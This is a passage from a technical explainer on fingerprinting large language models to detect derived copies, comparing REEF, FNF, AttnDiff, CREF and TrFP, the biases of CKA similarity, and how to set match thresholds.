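| Average CKA with Llama-2-7b | Derived models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Across layers | 0.9585 | 0.2361 |
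| Layer 18 only | 0.9973 | 0.2223 |

The reported scores were above 0.8 for the derived models and below 0.5 for the unrelated ones, so any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.8 would have separated the two groups. The later tests used only layer 18 because one layer was enough and took less computing.

They also tried a different kernel, in which similarity falls to zero as the distance between two representations grows. The derived models still scored above 0.95 on average, so the team kept the faster linear version.

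### How many texts, and which ones

Zhang and colleagues tested how many texts REEF needs by increasing the number from 10 to 1,000 in steps of 10, using five derived and five unrelated models. The derived models scored close to 1 throughout. The unrelated models' scores fell as texts were added and settled below 0.2. Most scores were stable after 200 to 300 texts.

Using too few texts makes unrelated models look alike. With only two texts, centring turns a layer's two representations into exact opposites, v and −v. The table K is then always the same pattern, 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, multiplied by the squared length of v. CKA does not depend on that multiplier, so any two layers that each represent the two texts differently score exactly 1. With more texts, the pattern can differ between layers, and the score can fall below 1.

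The choice of texts matters as well. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other datasets:

- SST2, which contains film reviews
- ConfAIde, which deals with privacy
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which deals with safety
- ToxiGen, which contains toxic and harmless statements about groups of people

Derived models scored higher than unrelated ones on every dataset, but the gap ranged from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on ToxiGen. If the derived models still score close to 1 on ToxiGen, the unrelated ones must average about 0.5, which is the cut-off. A threshold chosen with one dataset therefore can't simply be reused with another.

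This can happen in the small network if the probe inputs are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which vary in only one direction. A single unit that adds its two inputs then has activations 2, −2, 4, −4 and a CKA of 1 with the original layer. On the earlier inputs, the same unit had activations 1, −1, 1, −1 and a CKA of only 0.71. Texts that differ mainly in a way that every language model detects would have a similar effect.

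Zhang and colleagues recommend TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap. That is a sensible choice, but it means their main results come from the most favourable of the five datasets they tried.

### Same architecture, different training data

To check that REEF doesn't merely detect a shared design, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with OpenLlama-7b and Amber, which use the Llama architecture but were trained on different data. They also compared successive generations, Llama-2-7b with Llama-3-8b and Internlm-7b with Internlm2-7b. Their heatmaps compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and all four model pairs look clearly less similar than Llama-2-7b does to itself. They don't give average scores for these pairs.

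Some of their other results suggest that OpenLlama's score may be higher than the heatmap implies. They tested Fusellm-7b, which combines Llama-2-7b with OpenLlama and MPT-7b. It scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b and 0.6713 with OpenLlama, and they count the second score as successfully tracing one of its sources. But since Fusellm-7b and Llama-2-7b are almost identical by this measure, OpenLlama should also score about 0.67 with Llama-2-7b.

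A CKA of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of 1.6 degrees between the two tables, and a CKA of 0.6713 to an angle of 47.8 degrees. The angle between Llama-2-7b and OpenLlama must therefore be between 46.2 and 49.5 degrees, so their CKA is between 0.65 and 0.69. By the same reasoning, the CKA between Llama-2-7b and MPT-7b is between 0.60 and 0.64.

But Zhang and colleagues list OpenLlama among the unrelated models that settled below 0.2, and MPT-7b among those below 0.5. The calculation assumes they used the same texts, layer and kernel for all these comparisons. Their description suggests they did, but some setting probably differed, or one set of figures is wrong.

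They also ran the reverse test, using separate training runs on the same data. They trained a model from scratch on the 57-billion-token corpus used for 1.5-Pints, a small published model, but changed the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. They then fine-tuned their model and gave the result further safety training. The final version is derived from the fine-tuned one but shares no weights with the published 1.5-Pints.

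| Layer | CKA with its own parent | CKA with the separately trained 1.5-Pints |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9983 | 0.7632 |
| 12 | 0.9978 | 0.7603 |
| 16 | 0.9908 | 0.7723 |
| 20 | 0.9884 | 0.7931 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that REEF still identifies the right parent. The parent scores higher at every layer, so an examiner who had both candidates would choose correctly. But an examiner who had only the published 1.5-Pints and used the 0.5 cut-off would call an independently trained model a copy, because training on the same data was enough to bring the score to between 0.76 and 0.79.

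Few developers train on exactly the same corpus, so this is an extreme case. But Tang and colleagues disputed the separation for ordinary models too, based on the later tests mentioned in the first section.

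## Other activation patterns used as fingerprints

REEF can give separately trained models high scores because they have learned similar things. Four methods from 2026 record other patterns in a model's activations. FNF looks for groups of neurons that are active together, and AttnDiff measures how attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes. CREF measures a model's responses to chosen concepts, and TrFP tracks how a representation changes from layer to layer. All four require access to the suspect model's activations.

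### FNF: groups of neurons that are active together

Neuroscientists identify networks in the brain by looking for regions whose activity rises and falls together during a scan. *FNF* applies the same analysis to the neurons of a language model. Its developers wanted to detect what they call weight repackaging, in which someone takes a published model, adds layers or makes it wider, trains it further and presents it as new. The procedure is:

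1. Run ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and record the output of a transformer block for every token. The result is a table with one row per token and one column per neuron.
2. Reduce the table to 64 dimensions and apply independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into components that are as independent of each other as possible. Each component gives every neuron a weight.
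3. For each component, keep only the neurons whose weights pass a fixed cut-off. These neurons form a group.
4. Average the activations of each group's neurons at every token, which gives the group an activity curve for each passage.
5. Repeat this for the other model, and correlate every curve from one model with every curve from the other. Average each correlation over the ten passages.
6. Take the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages as the score.

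The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the values rather than the values themselves. Suppose a group in the source model has activities of 1, 5, 2 and 9 over four tokens, and a group in the suspect model has activities of 10, 30, 20 and 31. The tokens rank in the same order in both groups, so the Spearman correlation is 1, although the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.87.

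Shuffling the neurons shouldn't change the curves. The two models can also have different widths, because each curve has one value per token however many neurons the layer has. But the formulas require both models to split a passage into the same number of tokens, and models from different developers often don't.

The researchers tested 24 published models and eight pruned copies. They also calculated CKA for each pair. The table shows some of the results. The Qwen models are the versions trained to follow instructions.

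| Models compared | How they are connected | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat | Fine-tuned | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-1.5-7b | Both fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b | 0.596 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7b and Mistral-11b | Layers added | 0.582 | 0.992 |
| Mistral-7b and Solar-10.7b | Layers added | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| ChatGLM2-6b and ChatGLM3-6b | Same design, partly different training data | 0.580 | 0.748 |
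| Qwen2.5-7b and Qwen1.5-7b | Successive generations | 0.575 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-7b and Qwen2.5-3b | Different sizes, same generation | 0.537 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-3-8b | Different developers | 0.377 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat and Amber | Same design, separate training | 0.302 | 0.367 |

*FNF* treats correlations above 0.5 as strong. All the pairs that share trained weights scored above 0.5, though one heavily pruned copy scored only 0.5007. The seven pairs that *FNF* regards as unconnected scored between 0.17 and 0.38. CKA was much less consistent, giving Qwen2.5-7b and Llama-3-8b a higher score than Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna. *FNF* also concludes that CKA fails to detect weight repackaging, but in its own results CKA missed Solar-10.7b and easily identified Mistral-11b.

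Even unrelated models probably share some patterns. If their groups varied at random from token to token, the highest of 4,096 averages would be about 0.06 for passages of 300 tokens. The actual scores were several times higher, perhaps because some groups in every model respond to punctuation or to the start of a passage.

The pairs in the middle of the table are a bigger problem. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, or two sizes of Qwen2.5, come from the same developer, and *FNF* counts their scores as correct detections of a family. But developers usually train each size separately, so these pairs may share data and methods without sharing any trained weights. Their scores are about the same as those of Vicuna and Solar, which contain another model's weights. FNF can therefore suggest that two models belong to the same family, but a score near 0.55 can't show whether one was made from the other.

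An owner could store just the activity curves. For ten passages of 300 tokens, that would be 192,000 numbers, or about 0.7 MiB.

### AttnDiff: how attention moves when one word changes

Each attention head in a transformer layer produces a table of how strongly every token draws on the tokens before it. *AttnDiff* compares these tables for two prompts that differ in one word and conflict in meaning, such as a sentence stating that parallel lines "never" intersect and the same sentence with "always".

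The researchers wrote 60 pairs of prompts, ten in each of six areas: code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. The range of topics matters because fine-tuning affects a model most in its speciality. WizardMath, for example, scored 0.965 with its parent on the mathematics prompts but 0.999 across all 60 pairs.

For each pair, the program records every head's attention table for both prompts and subtracts the first table from the second. If one prompt has more tokens, the program averages neighbouring entries before subtracting, so that the tables are the same size.

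Suppose a prompt has two tokens. The first can draw only on itself, while the second divides its attention equally between the two. After the change of word, the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to itself. The difference between the tables is then:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| **First token** | 0 | 0 |
| **Second token** | 0.4 | −0.4 |

AttnDiff reduces each difference table to its three largest singular values. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The example contains only one pattern, whose strength is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The strength would be the same if attention had moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. The singular values therefore measure how much attention moved and how concentrated the change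 was, but not which tokens gained or lost attention.

Llama-2-7b has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each pair of prompts gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. AttnDiff compares two models' sets of numbers with linear CKA, using the prompt pairs as the probe inputs. The comparison works for models with different numbers of layers or heads, and reordering the heads doesn't change the result.

The examiner has to run 120 prompts through the suspect model, which takes about five minutes for a model with seven billion weights on one Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU.

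#### What the subtraction contributes

The researchers also made fingerprints from the original prompts alone, without subtracting anything. CodeLlama and Llemma, two heavily retrained descendants of Llama-2-7b, scored only 0.51 and 0.29 against their parent. The subtraction raised both scores to 0.99 and lowered the average for eight unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16. This may be because much of an attention table reflects grammar and word position, which the two prompts share, so the subtraction removes it.

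Other choices had smaller effects. Unrelated models scored an average of 0.34 with prompts of about ten words, compared with 0.16 with prompts of about 30 words. Doubling the length to 60 words made almost no difference. Unrelated models scored too high with 15 or fewer prompt pairs, but about 30 pairs were enough for stable results. Keeping five singular values instead of three widened the gap between related and unrelated models only slightly, so the main advantage of three is a smaller fingerprint.

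#### How well it separated the models

The researchers' largest test compared Llama-2-7b with 36 derived and 33 unrelated models. The area under the ROC curve was 0.988, which means a randomly chosen derived model would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one about 99% of the time. REEF did almost as well on the same models, with 0.987.

With a cut-off of 0.25, AttnDiff identified all 36 derived models, but its reported precision of 0.8182 implies that it also misclassified eight of the 33 unrelated models as derived. With a cut-off of 0.90, it misclassified no unrelated models, but the published figures imply that it missed eight derived ones.

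Some of the low scores for unrelated models are hard to reconcile with the other results. *AttnDiff* gives Fusellm-7b a score of 0.9962 with Llama-2-7b and 0.7851 with MPT-7b. As in the previous section, these scores correspond to angles, in this case 5.0 and 38.3 degrees. The angle between Llama-2-7b and MPT-7b must then be between 33.3 and 43.3 degrees, and their score between 0.73 and 0.84. The published score for that pair is 0.2193. Either the two experiments used different settings or one of the figures is wrong. Tang and colleagues later found that AttnDiff scores for unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, which is closer to the calculated range than to the published score.

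#### A version for people who can't see the attention tables

Some services show customers the probability the model gives to every possible next token. In a small trial, AttnDiff used the logarithms of these probabilities instead of attention, again subtracting the first prompt's values from the second's.

The trial compared one related and one unrelated model. The related model scored 0.96 without the subtraction and 0.82 with it, while the unrelated model's score fell from 0.86 to 0.58, so the subtraction widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.24. Two models are too few to set a threshold, and the original code for the trial is no longer available. *AttnDiff* includes a reconstructed procedure, but the researchers haven't yet rerun the trial with it.

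### CREF: responses along concept directions

A language model's representations of texts that involve a concept often differ from its other representations in a consistent direction. A common way to find this direction is to subtract the average representation of texts without the concept from the average representation of texts with it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by one such direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is linked to the model's tendency to refuse.

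CREF, which shares some developers with TrFP, uses several concepts. Tang and colleagues describe it as measuring a model's responses along concept directions and using linear CKA to compare them. They ran it with ten concepts and 200 texts for each.

A response along a direction is a single number. Suppose a layer has two units, and its average representation is (4, 1) for texts with a concept and (1, 1) for texts without it. The difference is (3, 0), so the concept direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). A new text with the representation (2, 5) has a response of 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2. Swapping the two units changes the representation to (5, 2) and the direction to (0, 1), but the response is still 2.

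CREF compresses a model far more than REEF does. Its fingerprint is 0.0076 MiB for a model of any size, which matches one four-byte number for each of the 2,000 texts. The drawback is that any capable model is likely to learn common concepts, and the unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' tests scored 0.692 on average.

### TrFP: how far each layer moves a representation

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, measures how a model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer. Two separately trained models may represent a text similarly at some layer but arrive at that representation through different changes. Each change depends on the layer's weights, which a derived model inherits from its parent.

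The examiner runs 200 texts through the model and records the vector for the last token, first as it enters the first layer and then after every layer. Call these vectors h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. TrFP calculates three numbers for each layer and text:

- The **relative update** is the length of the change that the layer makes, divided by the length of the vector it started from: ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖.
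- The **difference from the previous layer** is how much the relative update has grown or shrunk: δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁. For the first layer it is 0.
- The **total distance** is how far the vector now is from where it began: eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖.

(The full formula for the relative update adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

In a model with two units in each layer, the first layer might change the vector for some text from (3, 4) to (3, 7). The change, (0, 3), has length 3, and the original vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the relative update is 3/5 = 0.6. The second layer might then change (3, 7) to (7, 7).

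| | Change | Relative update | Difference from previous layer | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: (3, 4) to (3, 7) | (0, 3) | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 0 | 3 |
| Second layer: (3, 7) to (7, 7) | (4, 0) | 4 / 7.62 = 0.53 | −0.07 | 5 |

The two changes have lengths 3 and 4, but the total distance is 5 because they are at right angles. If the second layer had moved the vector back to (3, 4), the total distance would be 0. This measurement therefore depends on the directions of the layers' changes as well as their sizes.

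#### Why reordering the units makes no difference

If someone swaps the two units throughout the model, the first layer changes (4, 3) to (7, 3). The change is (3, 0), which still has length 3, and the starting vector still has length 5, so the relative update is still 0.6.

The same is true at any size. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and reordering the entries doesn't change the sum. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, every hₗ becomes hₗP, so the change from one layer to the next becomes hₗ₊₁P − hₗP = (hₗ₊₁ − hₗ)P, which has the same length. The relative update, the total distance and the difference between two relative updates therefore stay the same.

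Someone can also reorder the units inside an attention or feed-forward block, but this doesn't change the block's output at all, so the vectors that TrFP records stay the same.

#### Making the three numbers comparable

Models can't be compared directly on these three numbers, because the total distance is often much larger than the other two. Suppose one model's numbers for a text are (0.6, −0.07, 5) and another's are (0.3, 0.1, 40). The second relative update is half the first, and the differences have opposite signs. Yet the cosine similarity is 0.99, because it depends almost entirely on the total distances.

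Tang and colleagues therefore standardise each number by subtracting its average over all the texts at the same layer, then dividing by its standard deviation over all of the model's layers and texts. For example, if three texts have relative updates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at a layer and the model's standard deviation is 0.1, the standardised values are −1, 0 and 1.

Tang and colleagues subtracted the typical size of each layer's update because a baseline that all texts share can hide the differences between them. The remaining value shows whether a particular text causes a larger or smaller change at that layer than the average text does. Two models match if the same texts are unusual at the same layers and in the same ways.

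#### Aligning the layers and calculating the score

Models can have different numbers of layers, so TrFP pairs layers by relative depth. If the shallower model has L̄ layers, the program chooses L̄ evenly spaced layers from the deeper one. Counting from zero, the position of the k-th choice in a model with L layers is

round(k(L − 1) / (L̄ − 1))

For a three-layer and a five-layer model, this pairs the first layers (0 and 0), the middle layers (1 and 2) and the last layers (2 and 4).

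For each pair of layers and each text, the program computes the cosine similarity between the source's three standardised numbers and the suspect's. The final score is the average of these similarities over all texts and then over all pairs of layers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and Tang and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a match, the same cut-off they apply to REEF.

This average gives every text equal weight at every layer. A text close to average at some layer has three standardised numbers near zero, so small errors can completely change the direction of the vector they form. That text still counts as much as one with a strong response.

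Alignment by relative depth also assumes that any added or removed layers are spread fairly evenly. If someone added ten layers near the end of a model, TrFP would pair many of the original layers with the wrong counterparts. Tang and colleagues report results for copies shrunk by pruning, but not for enlarged ones such as Solar-10.7b.

#### Which of the three numbers matter

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP with every combination of the three numbers. The table below converts their percentages into counts, out of 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Its last four columns give the average similarity between source models and altered copies. Quantised copies are those whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

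| Numbers used | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs matched | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Quantised | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update (ρ) | 2 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| Difference (δ) | 7 | 0 | 0.569 | 0.312 | 0.717 | 0.629 |
| Total distance (e) | 4 | 46 | 0.959 | 0.885 | 0.792 | 0.714 |
| ρ and δ | 2 | 0 | 0.828 | 0.666 | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| ρ and e | 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.767 |
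| δ and e | 1 | 0 | 0.962 | 0.886 | 0.836 | 0.751 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.880 | 0.806 |

The total distance is the most stable after fine-tuning and pruning, but on its own it wrongly matches 46 unrelated pairs. Combining it with the relative update removes all the errors. Adding the difference between layers further raises the scores of altered copies but corrects no more classifications.

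The differences add no new information because they can be calculated by subtracting relative updates, although Tang and colleagues say that the three numbers capture complementary information. Including the differences may still help because the score compares each layer separately, and they let each comparison take the previous layer into account.

The three rows for single numbers may show only how often the signs agreed. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs, whatever their sizes. If the researchers kept the same scoring formula for these rows, the relative update's score of 0.833 after fine-tuning would mean that about 92% of the signs matched. Some of the improvement from using two or three numbers may therefore arise because the score then also reflects their relative sizes.

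#### How many texts it needs, and which ones

Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14b with its instruction-trained version and with instruction-trained models from six other families. The scores fluctuated noticeably with 10 to 20 texts but were close to the 1,000-text scores with about 100 to 200, so the researchers chose 200. Small sets are probably unreliable because the standardisation uses an average over the texts, which one unusual text can shift considerably when there are few.

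They repeated the test with five datasets, covering toxicity, privacy, factual accuracy, social bias and safety. The scores varied, but the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14b scored much higher than the unrelated models on all five. One of these unrelated models was Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct, the kind of close relative that FNF counts as a match. But the test included only one related model, so it doesn't show whether the choice of texts would matter more for a heavily altered copy.

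TrFP's standard texts come from ToxiGen, the dataset on which REEF had the narrowest gap between derived and unrelated models. The owner has to keep the chosen texts secret, because someone who knew them could train a copy to score low on them.

#### Storage

An owner with many models has to store a fingerprint for each one. Tang and colleagues calculated the sizes below, in MiB, for Llama-2-7b and two much larger models.

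| Method | Llama-2-7b | GLM-4.5 (355 billion weights) | Kimi K2 (1,043 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 3.1250 | 3.9063 | 5.4688 |
| AttnDiff | 0.7031 | 6.0645 | 2.6807 |
| TrFP | 0.0732 | 0.2106 | 0.1396 |
| CREF | 0.0076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |

TrFP stores three numbers for each text and layer. For 200 texts and the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b, that makes 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers. The width of the layers makes no difference, so GLM-4.5, with 92 layers, has a larger fingerprint than Kimi K2, which has 61 layers but about three times as many weights. AttnDiff's fingerprint also grows with the number of attention heads, so its size varies more between models.

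## Setting a threshold that unrelated models do not pass

An examiner who has calculated a similarity score still has to decide how high it must be to count as a match. Many unrelated models score close to 0.5 or higher on CKA, although researchers usually set the cut-off for CKA-based fingerprints at 0.5 on the assumption that such models score well below it. These high scores are partly due to a statistical bias in CKA, which researchers know how to correct. The rest of the similarity arises because separately trained language models come to represent texts in similar ways, and it remains after any correction.

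### Why random noise can score 0.976

Tang and colleagues filled two tables with independent random numbers, as if two models had each produced 8,192 activations for each of 200 texts. The CKA between the tables was still 0.976.

CKA compares two tables of similarities, K and L, with one entry for every pair of texts. Each diagonal entry compares a text with itself. Suppose there are n texts and d units, and every activation is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry is then a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0 and its square averages d.

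The numerator of CKA adds up the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. Off the diagonal, these are negative as often as positive and roughly cancel. The n diagonal products don't cancel, and they add up to about nd². The denominator uses the sums of squares, ΣKᵢⱼ² and ΣLᵢⱼ², in which nothing cancels. Each is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the other entries. So

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

(Centring changes the individual entries slightly but leads to the same formula.)

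For 8,192 units and 200 texts, this gives 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976, which matches the measured value. With the same 200 texts, noise would score 0.953 for a layer of 4,096 units, the width of Llama-2-7b's. An examiner would need 4,096 texts to bring that score down to 0.5, and 36,864 to bring it down to 0.1.

In real activations, unlike noise, many units in a layer rise and fall together, so a layer with thousands of units may vary mainly in a few dozen directions. The formula then applies approximately, with the number of directions in place of d. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 0.2223 for unrelated models at layer 18. This would be impossible if those layers behaved like thousands of independent units, but about 57 equally strong directions would be enough to produce it by chance.

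### Correcting the score

Since the diagonal causes the bias, the correction leaves it out. Song and colleagues published a suitable version of HSIC, the quantity inside CKA, in 2012:

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (ΣK̃)(ΣL̃) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred tables with zeros on the diagonal. ΣK̃ and ΣL̃ are the sums of all their entries, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of their i-th rows. The second and third terms centre the tables. Using HSICᵤ in the CKA formula cut the score of Tang and colleagues' random tables from 0.976 to 0.001.

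The corrected score can be negative. In the small network, the single unit with activations 1, −1, 1, −1 had a CKA of 0.71 with the original layer, and its corrected score is 0.5. The unit with activations 1, 1, −1, −1 goes from 0 to −1. (Four inputs are the fewest the formula allows, so these are extreme values.)

The correction also makes CKA sensitive to whether the texts match. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that ordinary CKA hardly changes when shuffling pairs each input in one system with the wrong input in the other. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language models' representations raised ordinary CKA, while corrected CKA stayed near its original level.

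Shuffling can also serve as a correction in its own right, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The examiner keeps the source model's texts in order, shuffles the suspect's and recalculates the score, typically 200 times. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and it is 0 if s is below τ. If a pair scored 0.72 and τ were 0.30, the calibrated score would be 0.60. This works for any similarity measure with a known maximum, and on random data it closely matched the existing correction for CKA.

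CKA is still biased if the examiner records only some of a layer's units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to CKA's denominator, which compares a sample of units with itself. An examiner who has the whole model can avoid the bias by recording every unit.

The correction makes much less difference for real language models than for random tables. Tang and colleagues applied REEF to the base and instruction-trained versions of seven models. Correcting the bias lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646, still well above 0.5.

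### Separately trained models become alike

Tang and colleagues then looked for what else could make unrelated models score so high. They compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another: Falcon3-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b, OLMo-2-7b, Qwen2.5-7b, Qwen2.5-14b and Qwen3-1.7b. On 200 TruthfulQA texts, every pair had a corrected CKA score between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, which come from different companies, scored 0.774.

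To test whether the shared transformer design explained the similarity, they replaced all the weights with random ones and measured again. The average fell to 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. Training therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all. Even an untrained network probably gives similar representations to texts that share many words, so two untrained networks can agree on which texts are alike.

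The result fits a broader hypothesis that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It says that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world. Huh and colleagues reported this even for models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

Gröger and colleagues repeated that comparison with 204 pairs of image and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Like Huh and colleagues, they found that ordinary CKA rose with the language models' ability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. Some were wide enough to have eight units for every input, and noise alone would score 8/9 at that ratio. Depth raises the score further because deeper models have more layers to compare, and the original study reported the best match among them. After calibration for both effects,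 the correlation between CKA and ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45.

Agreement on nearest neighbours survived. This score counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two measures differ in more than scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

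This criticism doesn't account for Tang and colleagues' average of 0.69, which they had already corrected for width. They also compared language models with one another, and two language models have more in common than a language model and an image model. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't solve the examiner's problem either, because it tests whether two models agree more than they would by chance, and unrelated language models do.

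### Fourteen source models against 56 candidates

Tang and colleagues' main test used eight versions of each of the same seven models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled ones. They took the 14 base and instruction-trained versions as source models and compared each with all 56 versions. Excluding comparisons of a model with itself, there were 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. PCS doesn't work on quantised models, so its test used 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

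| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | True positive rate | True negative rate | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% | 0 |
| ICS | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% | 0 |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% | 672 |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% | 658 |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% | 480 |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

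All the rates use a cut-off of 0.5. The three methods that failed all rely on CKA, although they apply it to different measurements. PCS and ICS compare weights, which don't seem to converge in this way. PCS missed seven related pairs and ICS missed six.

Only TrFP, the researchers' own method, made no errors. They had an interest in the older methods doing badly, and they appear to have tested different combinations of TrFP's three measurements on the same pairs, so the perfect score may slightly overstate its accuracy. But several of them also developed CREF, and they reported that it did almost as badly as REEF.

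### Why two groups got such different scores from REEF

Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 0.2361 for unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues reported 0.728. The choice of layers doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many layers and Tang and colleagues used only layer 18, but Zhang and colleagues' average for layer 18 alone was even lower than 0.2361.

The choice of models probably matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared one source, Llama-2-7b, with six models from 2023 and early 2024. If Llama-2-7b is unusual at layer 18, all six scores would be low. Tang and colleagues used 14 sources, most of them newer.

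*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) found a similar problem with newer models. REEF's heatmaps for Llama-3.2-3b looked nearly the same whether the other model was a fine-tuned copy, a smaller Llama or the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b. The paper attributes this to the models' file format. But a format that preserves the weights shouldn't affect the activations, so convergence or bias seems a more likely cause.

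The texts matter too. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models on the five datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used. The scores varied widely and reached 0.6783 on the film reviews of SST2. Even the original source model can therefore exceed the cut-off with unrelated models. (Both this paper and the previous one propose rival fingerprints.)

The two groups' procedures must also have differed, because they report different results for pairs they both tested. For Llama-2-7b and its cut-down version, Sheared-llama-1.3b, Zhang and colleagues report 0.9676 and Tang and colleagues report 0.5726, although both used layer 18 and 200 texts from TruthfulQA. They may have chosen different texts or joined the questions to the answers differently. Tang and colleagues used each text's last token, whereas Zhang and colleagues don't specify a token in their description of REEF.

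Another possibility is a step that the published formula leaves out. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, reran REEF on 34 models and divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's usual preprocessing. (This Zeng is not the lead author of *HuRef*.) This step gives every unit equal weight, so a few units with very large activations can no longer determine almost the whole score. The layer then varies in more directions, which raises the chance score. If one group standardised the activations and the other didn't, their scores wouldn't be comparable.

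Running each group's code on the other's models and texts would show how much each difference contributes. Until someone does that, a REEF cut-off of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

### Would a different cut-off help?

A higher cut-off would remove many of REEF's false matches, but it can't completely separate related models from unrelated ones. In Tang and colleagues' smaller test with corrected CKA, Qwen3-1.7b-Base scored 0.674 with its own instruction-trained version and 0.685 with the separately trained Qwen2.5-7b-Base, so the second pair passes any cut-off that the first pair passes.

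Zeng and colleagues found the same kind of overlap. They tested 34 models, which gave 22 pairs of a model and its direct parent and 337 pairs from different families. The area under REEF's ROC curve was 0.968, so on average a parent pair scored lower than about 11 of the 337 unrelated pairs. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 models and in the top three for 21. It therefore seems more useful for shortlisting possible parents than for deciding whether a particular model is a copy. Wu worked on both this study and Tang and colleagues' retest, so the two are not fully independent.

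A threshold is more likely to work for AttnDiff, because its related pairs averaged 0.988, but it would have to be very high. The 672 unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and 192 of them scored below 0.5, so the other 480 must have averaged at least 0.85. In *AttnDiff*'s own test, a threshold of 0.90 already missed eight of 36 derived models.

That test also gives very different results for REEF. At a cut-off of 0.5, REEF wrongly matched none of the 33 unrelated models and missed eight related ones. The test isn't a fully independent check, though. Many of its REEF scores for derived models match Zhang and colleagues' published figures to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers who ran the test copied those scores instead of measuring them again.

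Lowering the cut-off for ICS can produce false matches, even though unrelated pairs averaged only 0.003 in the retest. In *AttnDiff*'s test, a cut-off of 0.10 made ICS match 27 of the 33 unrelated models. The right cut-off evidently depends on the implementation, so an examiner who takes one from a paper has to check it against unrelated models first.

### How many false alarms a perfect score can hide

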